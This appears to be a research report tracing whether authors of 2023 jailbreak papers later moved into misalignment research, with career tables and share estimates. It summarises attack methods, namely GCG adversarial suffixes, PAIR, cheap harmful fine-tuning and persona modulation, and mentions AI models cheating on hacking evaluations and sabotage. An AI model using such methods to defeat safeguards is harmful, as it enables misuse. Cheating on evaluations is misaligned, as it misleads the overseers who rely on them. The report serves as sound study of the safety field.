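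Arditi's next project counts as alignment research under the rule set out earlier, although explaining refusals does not, because refusals mainly limit misuse. *Toward Steering LLM Personality* describes persona vectors, a method that Runjin Chen and colleagues developed for finding and controlling character traits such as sycophancy, which a model can pick up in training without anyone intending it. Arditi, who calls persona vectors "our recent work", was in Anthropic's fellowship programme in May 2025. A persona vector is again a direction in a model's activations, but it tracks behaviour that can arise without an attacker.

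### Carlini's warning, and a reply

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini called himself "the ghost of Christmas yet to come" and warned alignment researchers that his field had made little progress in nine thousand papers on altered images. Yet the field had a great advantage, because a program can find an image classifier's bugs automatically, whereas people have to hunt for the bugs in ordinary compiled software one by one.

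Researchers still fooled themselves. Carlini broke the defence by changing one character, which reversed the direction of the attack used to test it. When he had run the published test before that change, the attack raised the classifier's accuracy from 92% to nearly 100%, a sign that it was pushing in the wrong direction. If experts could miss this in a problem with an exact score, he expected worse from alignment, where researchers would claim robustness without being able to define it.

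Carlini therefore advised choosing a problem that doesn't contain the whole adversarial-example problem. Preventing a chatbot from ever explaining how to build a bomb, whatever anyone types, does contain it, without even the limit ε on how much an attacker may change the input. He acknowledged that the adversarial-example problem may have been unreasonably hard, since it gave the attacker complete access to the model and control over every pixel. Alignment researchers can study attackers with less access and control.

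One approach to safety is to avoid building a system that searches for its own overseer's mistakes. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI's researchers argue that an aligned system isn't necessarily dangerous just because outsiders can trick it. They worry more about the helper systems used in training. Zou's lie detector could become one of these, depending on how developers use it. Monitoring a finished model puts little optimization pressure on the detector, but training a model to pass it brings back the adversarial-example problem. When an audience member asked whether the measurements were robust enough for use in training, Zou replied that a measurement stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

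The best reply to Carlini is that looking for the worst case is useful even if no model will ever be robust in the worst case. Carlini made part of this argument himself, saying that an attacker gives a good estimate of how bad things can get. Javier Rando similarly writes in *Javier Rando*, an undated Future of Life Institute profile, that evaluations should adapt to look for worst-case behaviour because it is likely to have the largest impact.

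A search that finds a failure is useful straight away. One case of sabotage proves that a model is capable of it, and the developer can study the case, retrain the model or add a monitor. The failures Perez and colleagues found showed which jokes to remove from the training data and which phrases to block. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking ability, which it could learn without a robust model. Even an unsuccessful search is informative if the researchers report how much effort they spent, because this gives a rough idea of the effort needed to find a failure.

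Failing to find a behaviour can't show that it is absent, and the failure is weaker evidence if the model can tell a test from real use. Carlini's warning therefore applies fully to anyone who promises a guarantee, but much less to Perez, Lynch and the government testers, who are looking for failures and can succeed without solving robustness.

### Who was already concerned

All five researchers in the table had some connection to safety or interpretability before publishing an attack on a language model, though some of these connections are weak.

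| Researcher | Earliest known connection | First published attack on a language model | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethan Perez | Read about AI risk as an undergraduate, before 2020 | February 2022 | Deceptive models, sabotage and further jailbreaks |
| Andy Zou | Moral behaviour of game-playing agents, 2021 | July 2023 | Representation engineering and circuit breakers |
| Javier Rando | Truthfulness of language models, from July 2022 | 2023 | Mostly attacks and security |
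| Aengus Lynch | Circuits in a small language model, April 2023 | December 2024 | Agentic misalignment |
| Andy Arditi | Interpretability training, winter 2023–24 | June 2024 | Persona vectors and other interpretability |

Perez is the clearest case of a researcher who worried about advanced AI before working on attacks. According to *Ethan Perez*, a profile by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he found the nonprofit's page on the world's most pressing problems as a student and then read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI. He was most inspired by a proposal to have two AI systems debate each other while a person judges who wins. He later considered leaving research to start a robotics company with a friend, but after a call with one of the nonprofit's advisers he decided to get more research experience and a doctorate.

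In May 2020 he won a doctoral fellowship from Open Philanthropy, which chose ten fellows from more than 380 applicants, partly for their interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale impacts a central focus of their research, according to *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. Dan Hendrycks and Stanislav Fort were in the same class, so both had shown this interest before they argued that robustness research bears on alignment.

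Perez has kept working on both attacks and alignment. In 2024 he co-wrote papers on models that tamper with their own rewards, whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, evaluating models for sabotage, and Best-of-N jailbreaking. According to MATS's *Ethan Perez*, he leads a team that works on both control and adversarial robustness.

Zou also started in safety research. He lists a 2021 paper on Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether an agent behaves morally while pursuing a reward. In April 2023 he and his colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, which uses 134 games to measure power-seeking, deception and other harmful behaviour. The attack that made him known came out that July. He therefore did not move from attacks to safety, but some of his co-authors may have. Zico Kolter, Matt Fredrikson and Zifan Wang developed the attack with him and also co-wrote the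 representation engineering paper, but that paper has 21 authors, so it is weak evidence that any one of the three changed direction.

Lynch comes closest to fitting the bridge argument, having published a jailbreak paper, Best-of-N, in December 2024 and a prominent misalignment paper six months later. Lynch is not counted as having shifted, because an earlier circuit paper qualifies as alignment work under the rule used here. That paper is about how a model compares two numbers, which arguably has little to do with misalignment, so Lynch could fairly be counted as having made a broad shift. However, Lynch worked on Best-of-N while training in AI safety at MATS, and was probably interested in safety before the attack succeeded.

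Arditi fits the prediction least well, because Arditi was never mainly an attack researcher. The refusal project also came out of MATS, in a group led by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, and the jailbreak was a by-product of trying to understand the model. Arditi has stayed in interpretability, and wrote in 2026 about what researchers mean by a "feature" and how models represent the structure of a graph.

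Rando is harder to place. According to his Future of Life Institute profile, he is concerned that people could gradually lose power by relying too heavily on AI, and that controlling a more intelligent technology could be among the hardest problems of the coming decades. But the profile lists red teaming among his past research topics, so it can't show that the concern came first. His publication list includes two papers from May and July 2022 on attacks on text classifiers and image models. That July he also began research on whether language models are truthful, and his language model jailbreaks followed in 2023. He could have come to safety through adversarial machine learning, which would fit the bridge argument, but the dates don't show what led him there.

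In 2023 Rando also joined Casper, Xander Davies and many others in writing an alignment survey on the problems with training models on human feedback. At about that time, his website listed "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, among the subjects that most excited him. A later version of the site, from after he joined Anthropic, lists data poisoning, red teaming at scale, the offensive abilities of models and the security of agents, but no longer includes scalable oversight.

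## Counting where the authors of five 2023 attack papers went

Perez, Zou, Lynch, Arditi and Rando were chosen as examples because they have published on both attacks and alignment or interpretability, so they can't show how common such careers are. To estimate that, one has to list attack researchers without regard to what they did later, and then look up every name. Five well-known attack papers from 2023 provide a convenient list of 28 people. Ten of them remain unchecked, so the count gives only a wide range for how many went on to study misalignment.

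### What existing data leave out

The most useful figures on the size of the field come from Stephen McAleese, who estimated in 2025 that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety. The figure for 2022 was about 300, so the field had grown by roughly 26% a year. McAleese listed 70 organisations and used their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications to guess how many people at each worked on safety.

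The 300 extra people could include many former jailbreak researchers or none. One of the largest categories in the dataset, miscellaneous technical research, combines jailbreaks and adversarial robustness with scalable oversight, so someone who moved from jailbreaks to scalable oversight would stay in the same category. The estimate also adds up headcounts by organisation instead of tracking individuals, so a former attack researcher looks the same as a new graduate.

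The figures for earlier years are less reliable. McAleese assumed that each organisation had always had its present staff, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers as far back as 2010. One reader remembered at most 30 people in the whole field in 2015, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Another reader noticed that the new version had raised all the historical numbers, and suggested that the current total might also be far too low.

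In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million employment records from 58 countries to track AI workers' moves between firms. They labelled each job AI or non-AI by searching its title and description for AI terms, and counted a move whenever a worker's next job was at a different parent company. In 2022, the 10% of firms that attracted the most AI workers hired 73% of those who moved, up from 55.8% in 2010. Which firms were at the centre of this market also changed more often than in other kinds of work.

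Those findings describe the job market that attack researchers entered, but the data stop in 2022, before any of the five papers appeared. Even updated data would label jobs only as AI or non-AI, so a researcher who left jailbreaks to study deceptive models would have the same label before and after. The network also includes only companies, so it would miss a doctoral student who goes from a university to OpenAI, or someone who changes subject without changing employer.

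In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. With help from OpenAI's o3-mini, they picked out 1,178 on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight subject categories. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four added half a paper to OpenAI's total.

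That is a sensible way to compare institutions, but it doesn't show what any one person worked on from year to year. Their definition of alignment is also much broader than misalignment, and covers fine-tuning and training on human feedback, which are how developers teach models to refuse requests. One of the five attack papers came entirely from researchers at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), which is not among the six universities.

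### The five papers

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG. The attack adds a string of tokens to a forbidden request and searches for the string that makes the model most likely to start its reply with agreement, such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". In symbols, it minimises

−log p(target | request + string),

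where p is the probability the model gives to that opening. At each step, the program uses the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change would affect this quantity, to shortlist replacements for the tokens in the string. It tests a random batch from the shortlist and keeps the best. The method drew out 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, an open model. Its six authors worked at Carnegie Mellon, the Center for AI Safety and Google DeepMind, and one of them also at Bosch.

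Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, all at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *Jailbroken* (2023). They traced jailbreaks to flaws in how developers train models for safety, and concluded that more data and larger models would not fix these flaws. They also suggested that researchers might look inside the models to see what safety training had done.

Six researchers at Penn wrote *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). Their method, PAIR, has one language model write jailbreaks for another and revise them after each failure. In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), co-author Alexander Robey writes that PAIR improves efficiency more than 250-fold over methods such as GCG.

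In the fourth paper, the attacker retrains the model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by training it on ten harmful examples, for under $0.20. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the refusals, but less. That result comes close to misalignment because nobody intends the damage, but the paper counts as attack research here because someone still has to ask the weakened model for something dangerous. The paper had seven authors, from Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM and Stanford.

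In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues (2023) used a language model to invent characters willing to answer harmful questions, then steered other models into playing them. GPT-4's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.23% to 42.5%. Of the six authors, three listed small AI companies as their affiliation, two listed universities, and one listed none.

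The five papers list 28 authors (6 + 3 + 6 + 7 + 6), and nobody appears twice. Their backgrounds vary. Robey trained in optimisation and control theory, and Patrick Chao, the first author of the PAIR paper, was a doctoral student in statistics. The bridge argument is about mainstream researchers like these. But Stephen Casper and Javier Rando had helped write the alignment survey on human feedback before the persona paper appeared.

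### Where the authors were last listed

The table lists the most recent dated position for each of the 18 people checked so far. "None found" in the last column means that no earlier misalignment research or statement of concern has turned up, though some may exist.

| Author | Post in 2023 | Latest known post | Main topic in 2025 and 2026 | Earlier misalignment work or concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
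| Andy Zou | Carnegie Mellon; Center for AI Safety | Carnegie Mellon, March 2025; also Gray Swan | Attacks and defences | Yes, from 2021 |
| Zifan Wang | Center for AI Safety | Scale AI, undated | Risks from agents; testing oversight | None found |
| Nicholas Carlini | Google DeepMind | Anthropic, October 2026 | Attacks; hacking by AI | Co-wrote a 2021 agenda that included alignment |
| Milad Nasr | Google DeepMind | OpenAI, October 2025 | Privacy and attacks | None found |
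| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon; Bosch | Carnegie Mellon, November 2025; also Gray Swan | Attacks and defences | None found |
| Matt Fredrikson | Carnegie Mellon | Gray Swan, October 2026 | Attacks on agents | None found |
| Alexander Wei | Berkeley | OpenAI, 2025 | Reasoning and mathematics | None found |
| Patrick Chao | Penn | OpenAI, October 2025 | Measuring capabilities | None found |
| Alexander Robey | Penn | Carnegie Mellon, November 2025 | Jailbreaks; robot safety | None found |
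| Edgar Dobriban | Penn | Penn, about 2024 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hamed Hassani | Penn | Penn, 2026 | Robot safety | None found |
| George Pappas | Penn | Penn, 2026 | Robot safety | None found |
| Eric Wong | Penn | Penn, 2025 | Explaining predictions; unlearning | None found |
| Xiangyu Qi | Princeton | OpenAI, March 2025 | Robustness | None found |
| Prateek Mittal | Princeton | Princeton, undated | Privacy and safeguards | None found |
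| Peter Henderson | Stanford | Princeton, undated | Safeguards for open models | None found |
| Stephen Casper | MIT | Harvard, after February 2026 | Robustness and alignment training | Yes, by mid-2023 |
| Javier Rando | ETH Zurich | Anthropic, after February 2025 | Attacks and security | Yes, from 2022 |

Some of these entries may be out of date. UMass Amherst's seminar schedule listed Nasr at Google in April 2025, but by October *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) listed Nasr at OpenAI. Robey's 2024 CV lists a postdoctoral post at Carnegie Mellon and consulting for Gray Swan, both planned to end in May 2026, and his next job is unknown.

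Sorted by employer, the 28 authors fall into six groups:

| Latest known employer | Authors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer, safeguards or security | Carlini, Nasr, Qi, Rando | 4 |
| Frontier developer, capabilities | Chao, Wei | 2 |
| Government | None | 0 |
| Other company or nonprofit | Fredrikson, Wang | 2 |
| University | Casper, Dobriban, Hassani, Henderson, Kolter, Mittal, Pappas, Robey, Wong, Zou | 10 |
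| Unchecked | Pin-Yu Chen, Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, Nika Haghtalab, Ruoxi Jia, Soroush Pour, Rusheb Shah, Jacob Steinhardt, Arush Tagade, Tinghao Xie, Yi Zeng | 10 |

Several people could be counted in more than one row. Counting Zou and Kolter under Gray Swan would change the split to eight at universities and four at other companies. Nasr's team at OpenAI is unknown, and he is counted in the security group because of his publications. The empty government row omits Casper's residency at the UK AI Security Institute.

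Seven of the 18 authors were professors in 2023, and only Fredrikson, who now runs Gray Swan, has clearly taken on a different main job. Another seven were doctoral students when their papers came out, and four of them (Chao, Qi, Rando and Wei) went to OpenAI or Anthropic. Robey moved from Penn to Carnegie Mellon, where Kolter supervised him. Casper was still a doctoral student at MIT in February 2026, when he appeared on The AI Policy Podcast's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026) as one of that report's writers. He has since moved to Harvard.

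Two of the four who joined developers left attack research for capabilities. One was Wei, first author of *Jailbroken*, who went from explaining why safety training fails to making models better at reasoning. Scientific American interviewed Wei about the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Wei said the team wanted general-purpose methods and had chosen mathematics because people can agree on whether a proof is correct. In June 2026, an automatically written TraeAI profile, *Alex Wei*, linked Wei to OpenAI's counterexample to an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős.

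Chao's case is less clear-cut. He co-wrote *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that uses the work of professionals in 44 occupations to test how well models do economically valuable tasks. It measures capabilities, which some people would count as part of safety testing, but it isn't misalignment research either way.

### Why a job title doesn't settle the topic

Sorting by employer doesn't show whether these researchers study misalignment, and team names are as poor a guide at OpenAI as at Anthropic. According to his MATS page, Christopher Choquette Choo, a frequent co-author of Nasr's, used to work in Google DeepMind's privacy and security group. He is now on OpenAI's Alignment team, where he works on privacy and adversarial machine learning. He isn't one of the 28, but a count by team name would record him as having moved into alignment even though his research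 interests stayed the same.

Titles and labels cause the same problem. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), including Kolter, Hassani and Pappas, wrote *Beyond alignment* about robots that people can trick into unsafe actions. They want layers of safeguards that account for the robot's surroundings. According to GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, they think work on aligning chatbots has neglected systems that act in the physical world. Despite its title, the paper is misuse research because it deals with an attacker manipulating the robot.

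Gray Swan's *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field* lists *Safety Pretraining*, a 2025 paper, under "alignment", but this report counts it mainly as protection against misuse. Robey, Zou, Fredrikson and Kolter all helped write it, so using Gray Swan's label would count four of the 18 as alignment researchers because of one paper. This use of the word goes back to GCG, where Zou and colleagues explained in a footnote that they used "alignment" in the narrow sense of keeping models from producing harmful content, though they expected their results to apply to other alignment goals.

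Twelve of the 18 researchers still worked mainly on attacks, security or safeguards: Carlini, Fredrikson, Hassani, Henderson, Kolter, Mittal, Nasr, Pappas, Qi, Rando, Robey and Zou. Chao and Wei worked on capabilities, Casper and Wang on a mix of topics that included misalignment, and Wong mostly on other machine learning. Dobriban's recent research is unknown.

The evidence is better for some of these researchers than for others. ML Anthology lists nine of Milad Nasr's papers from 2025. Five are about privacy, such as whether someone can tell which documents a model was trained on, and four are about attacks or the strength of safeguards. One of those four, written with Carlini, Qi, Mittal, Henderson and others, tested how long safeguards on open models survive further training. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of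 the time. One of the defences they tested was circuit breakers, which Zou had helped develop.

An OpenAI Superalignment grant helped pay for Xiangyu Qi's doctoral research, according to his page at Princeton CITP. Superalignment was OpenAI's programme on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Qi's subject seems to have stayed the same despite the alignment funding. The CITP page describes his research as finding security and safety vulnerabilities, and MATS describes his job at OpenAI as making language models robust.

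### Who might count as a shift

None of the 18 people clearly made a strict shift, which means having no earlier concern about misalignment and now working mainly on it. Four come close to a broad shift, which requires only one substantial piece of misalignment research.

Wang is the strongest case for a shift. His doctorate, finished at Carnegie Mellon in 2023, was mostly on robustness and on explaining what neural networks do. After GCG, he helped write the paper on representation engineering. At Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, he has listed "alignment failure" among his interests. He describes attacking both models and the oversight systems meant to limit the damage from a misaligned model. This is just enough to count as a broad shift. Wang already worked for the Center for AI Safety when he helped write GCG, so he may well have been concerned about misalignment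 before then, but the rule counts only published work or a stated concern, not where someone worked.

Kolter and Fredrikson also helped write the representation engineering paper but have otherwise kept working on attacks and defences, so their cases are best left undecided.

Carlini's case is uncertain because of his earlier work. He is an author of Anthropic's 2026 analysis of its own models' misconduct, which is misalignment research. But he also co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021. Under the rule, that paper's alignment agenda counts as earlier work on misalignment, so he can't be classed as a shift.

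Zou, Casper and Rando are also ineligible, because their concern predates their 2023 attack papers. Rando would be harder to classify if the count began with his 2022 attacks on other kinds of model.

Steinhardt is also ineligible, although his current work has not been checked. In 2021 he co-wrote both the agenda with Carlini and the Jiminy Cricket paper with Zou.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a list has n authors, of whom s have shifted and u are unresolved. The share who shifted is at least s/n, if none of the unresolved authors did, and at most (s + u)/n, if they all did.

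Leaving out the five authors with earlier misalignment work or concern (Carlini, Casper, Rando, Steinhardt and Zou) reduces n from 28 to 23. For strict shifts, s is 0 and u is 10, which counts Dobriban and the unchecked authors other than Steinhardt. For broad shifts, s is 1 (Wang) and u is 12, because Kolter and Fredrikson are also unresolved.

| Kind of shift | Authors included | n | s | u | Lowest share | Highest share |
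|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | All | 28 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 36% |
| Broad | All | 28 | 1 | 12 | 4% | 46% |
| Strict | Without those already concerned | 23 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 43% |
| Broad | Without those already concerned | 23 | 1 | 12 | 4% | 57% |

The last two rows matter more for the bridge argument. On these figures, only a minority of authors with no known earlier concern made a strict shift, even if every unresolved author did. A majority could have made a broad shift, but only if at least 11 of the 12 unresolved authors did.

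That is unlikely, judging by the few later papers found for the unchecked authors. Zeng and Jia co-wrote a 2024 paper, listed in ML Anthology's entry *Robey, Alexander*, that called for legal protection for people who test AI systems. Xie co-wrote the 2025 paper on safeguards for open models. So all three were still working on red teaming or safeguards after 2023. They may also have done misalignment research, so they still count as unknown.

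The persona paper could change the result in a different way. Casper and Rando, its easiest authors to place, were already concerned. If its other four authors were too, they would drop out of both n and u, and the highest possible share of strict shifts would fall to 6/19, or 32%.

Carlini would be a second case of a broad shift if his name on the 2021 agenda doesn't count as earlier concern and the 2026 analysis counts as substantial research. The range without those already concerned would then rise to between 2/24 and 14/24 (8% to 58%). The strict range would barely change, because most of his work is still about attacks.

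Of the 13 authors who showed no earlier concern and whose cases are clear enough to judge, none made a strict shift. With so few people, this is weak evidence about attack researchers in general. If one in ten made such a shift, a random group of 13 would still contain none about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). If one in five did, that would happen about 5% of the time. The 13 are not a random group, so these figures are only a rough guide.

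PAIR is a small separate test, because its authors came from statistics, control theory and mainstream machine learning, and none had a known earlier concern about misalignment. Of the five other than Dobriban, one went into capabilities, three applied their knowledge of jailbreaks to robots, and Wong returned mostly to other subjects. Wong's 2025 papers include one on explaining a model's predictions, one on making models forget copyrighted text, and one that gives a theory of how attackers subvert rules a model is supposed to follow. None of the five took up misalignment in their public work.

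### How far the count can be trusted

The five papers were hand-picked and are famous, so their authors probably got better offers from frontier developers than most attack researchers did. Another five papers might give a different answer, particularly if they came from groups with closer ties to AI safety. Picking only papers like Shah and colleagues' might have turned up plenty of later misalignment research but hardly anyone who was new to the subject.

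Co-authoring one attack paper also doesn't make someone an attack researcher by the definition set out earlier. Much of Nasr's research was on privacy, Pappas already had a long career in control theory, and jailbreaks were one of several subjects Wong worked on. There is little reason to expect a single jailbreak paper to have changed their direction, so including them probably makes shifts look rarer than they would be among full-time attack researchers.

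Senior authors have the same effect. A professor has students, grants and a reputation tied to a subject, and seldom leaves it within three years. Excluding the professors leaves seven of the 13 clear cases: Chao, Henderson, Nasr, Qi, Robey, Wang and Wei. There are still no strict shifts and one broad shift among them, but seven people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

The largest gap in this count is unpublished work inside companies. Strauss and colleagues point to signs that developers increasingly keep research findings to themselves, so a person's publications may reflect their actual job late or never. Chao, Nasr, Qi and Wei all work at OpenAI, and any of them could be studying misalignment without publishing on it. Treating all four as unknown would raise the highest possible share of strict shifts, excluding those already concerned, from 10/23 to 14/23, or 61%. Looking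 up the unchecked authors would take a few days and remove most of the other uncertainty, but only the four researchers or their employer could confirm what they work on.

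## What moved people: attack research, stronger models, hiring or prior concern

Even if several of the unchecked authors turned out to be studying misalignment, that would not show that attack research led them there. Between 2023 and 2026, models improved enormously, employers advertised more safety jobs, and fear of an AI catastrophe became more respectable among researchers. Researchers who had never attacked a model saw the same changes as those who wrote jailbreak papers in 2023.

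An attack researcher could have moved to misalignment research for at least four reasons: the attacks themselves, the growing abilities of models, a job or grant offer, or a concern they already had. These explanations differ in when we would expect the move, and in whether we would expect it from similar researchers who did no attack work.

| Explanation | When concern should appear | Similar researchers who did no attack work |
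|---|---|---|
| Attack research changed minds | After the first attacks on language models | Should move less often |
| Stronger models changed minds | After large improvements in models | Should move about as often |
| Jobs and grants drew people | After the new job or grant, or never | Should move as often if employers want them equally |
| Concern came first | Before the first attack | Should move as often if they were equally concerned |

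More than one explanation can be true of the same person. A student who was slightly worried about AI in 2021 might have chosen to study jailbreaks for that reason, become more worried as models improved, and then taken a job that came with a new research topic.

### Researchers' own accounts

Nicholas Carlini has given the fullest account of changing his mind, which he attributes to stronger models. He wrote *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025) in the week between leaving Google and starting at Anthropic, as a message to the person he was five years earlier, when AI did not worry him. He first heard a serious case for worrying in 2019, at a dinner OpenAI held to discuss GPT-2, an early language model. Carlini went as Google's representative, to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did prove harmless, but he now thinks he was "right for the wrong reasons", since it was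 harmless only because it was incompetent, and the people who worried about its successors had a point.

Carlini was already an expert at breaking machine-learning systems when he went to that dinner and argued against worrying about advanced AI, so doing attack research had not been enough to make him worry. The case he thinks would have persuaded him in 2019 starts with the claim that models will become much more capable. He tells readers who reject that claim that nothing else in the essay will convince them.

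The essay uses attack research to show how attackers could exploit capable models. Carlini imagines fraudsters adding a strange string of characters to loan applications so that a bank's model approves them, and an attacker manipulating factory robots into destroying the goods they are making. He also cites jailbreaks as a reason to doubt that refusals will stop a malicious person from getting dangerous help. He does not draw on his own field in the shorter discussion of AI wiping out humanity.

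He had become worried about AI, but misalignment was not his main worry. He considers extinction "strictly less likely" than misuse and social harms such as mass surveillance, job losses and concentrated power, and expects those harms to come first. He reasons that a system able to kill everyone would need more intelligence and independence than one that puts people out of work. He concedes that this argument fails if AI goes from generally capable to superhuman within days or weeks, which he thinks unlikely. If governments do nothing, he sees at least a 10% chance that American unemployment will exceed 10% within five years.

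His work changed in the same way. In *Are large language models worth it?* (2025), based on a conference talk, Carlini says that two or three years earlier he spent almost all his time on adversarial examples and related security problems. By November 2025 he was spending about half of it on risks he would once have called science fiction. His two examples both concern misuse: measuring how well models can automate hacking, and preventing jailbreaks that would help someone make a biological weapon. He wrote of misalignment, "I don't know how to do research effectively in this area", and encouraged anyone who did to try.

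Ten months later, Carlini co-wrote Anthropic's analysis of its own models' misconduct. By then he worked at Anthropic, which had real incidents to study. Stronger models and a new employer can explain this step without assuming that he was belatedly applying a lesson from image classifiers, although his experience with attacks was no doubt useful.

Alexander Panfilov, a doctoral student in Tübingen, fits the bridge argument more closely. On a personal website, Panfilov writes of loving jailbreaks and red teaming for misuse, but of lately spending more time on red teaming for AI control, which is a misalignment subject. Panfilov adds, "Roughly four days a week I am an AI doomer," but doesn't explain how that came about. One of Panfilov's advisers, Maksym Andriushchenko, leads a group called AI Safety and Alignment, so the influence may have come from colleagues.

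Andriushchenko's career followed the predicted order. In a talk, Andriushchenko (2025) listed a doctorate on robustness and generalisation, then two years on the safety of language models, and now the "science of AI safety". MATS lists scheming and scalable oversight among Andriushchenko's subjects as a mentor, alongside adversarial robustness. The list of stages does not show why Andriushchenko moved from one to the next.

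Other accounts describe researchers following the technology. A researcher who went from physical-world adversarial examples to language models recalls in *My Research Journey Part 1* that many people in related fields turned to the safety and security of language models after their rise in 2022. Language models also gave Zico Kolter a reason to return to attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), a talk about GCG, he joked that he had thought he was finally out of adversarial attacks, "but just when you think you're out, they pull you back in."

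None of these five researchers says that attack work made them worry about misaligned AI. Few researchers write about why they changed subject, so there may well be others who would say it did. Rando's 2025 advice to leave jailbreaks for harder problems suggests another motive, tiring of a subject that has stopped producing new ideas.

### Stronger models and the rest of the field

If stronger models changed minds, they should also have changed the minds of researchers who did not work on attacks. In testimony to Canada's parliament, David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, recalled already worrying in 2012 that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and finding that nobody in the field was really thinking about it. Krueger has since described two later changes.

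The first shift began around 2020. Language models such as GPT-3 had impressive abilities, but getting them to use those abilities took specialist skill. Alignment methods made this much easier, and researchers who had dismissed the alignment problem came to accept it as a central technical one. Krueger recalls that the methods' usefulness drew them in, and that most did not seriously engage with the concern about extinction.

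The other change came in 2021 and 2022, when researchers with careers at least as long as Krueger's began to express serious fears of extinction and ask what they should do. Both changes came before the 2023 jailbreak papers, so an attack researcher who became worried in 2023 might have been part of a wider shift among researchers.

This is one person's memory of conversations, not a count. Krueger was known for worrying about extinction, so colleagues who shared that fear were more likely to seek Krueger out, which would make it look more common than it was. The same bias makes it more believable that most of the earlier newcomers did not share the fear, since Krueger would have been well placed to notice if they had.

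Carlini's quick survey of a conference on language models suggests that stronger models did not move large numbers of researchers into safety. He judged that about 80% of the 2025 papers were about making models better, while 20% were on something close to safety by a very generous count and about 10% by a stricter one. The split had been about the same in 2024, even though the best models' accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 55% to 92% in between. A steady share could still mean more safety researchers if the conference was growing, and an influx of new capabilities researchers could mask some who had switched to safety. But better models evidently drew people to capabilities too, including Alexander Wei, who moved from jailbreaks to mathematical reasoning.

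Carlini also found that hearing about the risks was not always enough to change what researchers worked on. After he gave a keynote at a cryptography conference, a cryptographer asked why he was trying to recruit people who had not made the problem and just wanted to work on their "nicely scoped math proofs". Carlini admitted he had no great answer. The bridge argument relies on well-defined problems to bring such people in, but researchers who love that kind of problem may be the hardest to move to vaguer work.

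### Jobs and grants

Researchers can change what they study because of a new job, even if their beliefs stay the same. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours runs a board of jobs that it thinks could help reduce the largest risks from AI. The board added an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, according to the nonprofit's *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025). The number levelled off during 2024, then hit a record in January 2025. Over the previous year, 80,000 Hours had seen fewer safety-related openings at OpenAI and more at Google DeepMind. It cautions that some of the growth may reflect its staff's own efforts, because they choose the jobs by judgement and have become better at finding them.

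These totals do not show which kinds of safety work grew. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analysed three years of postings from the same board, up to March 2026. Of 645 jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, 48.7% called for information security skills and 37.1% for research skills, but only 8% called for both. Information security includes protecting a company's networks and model weights, so the 48.7% figure overstates the demand for people who can jailbreak chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute posted 215 jobs, just over half of them for researchers.

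Zurek sorts jobs by skill, so a job attacking refusals and a job studying deceptive models would both count as research. The analysis also combines all three years. The only evidence of growth by subject is people's impressions. For example, someone who runs a tracker of safety jobs saw evaluations, red teaming and preparedness (assessing a model's most dangerous abilities) growing fastest. On a different job board, red-team and safeguards roles stayed open for a median of 52 days, compared with 41 for alignment and interpretability roles. Red teamers may be slightly harder to hire, but a listing can also close because the company withdrew the job.

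Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026, according to *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026). Over the previous year, sales and related roles grew from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. The number of research jobs can still rise while their share of a fast-growing total falls, and one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none.

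Smaller safety organisations mostly want experienced people. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight of them on June 17. Only 6% (about four jobs) were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a shortage of senior people to supervise newcomers was making employers extremely selective. A candidate's best recommendation was having already worked with the employer or with someone the employer trusted.

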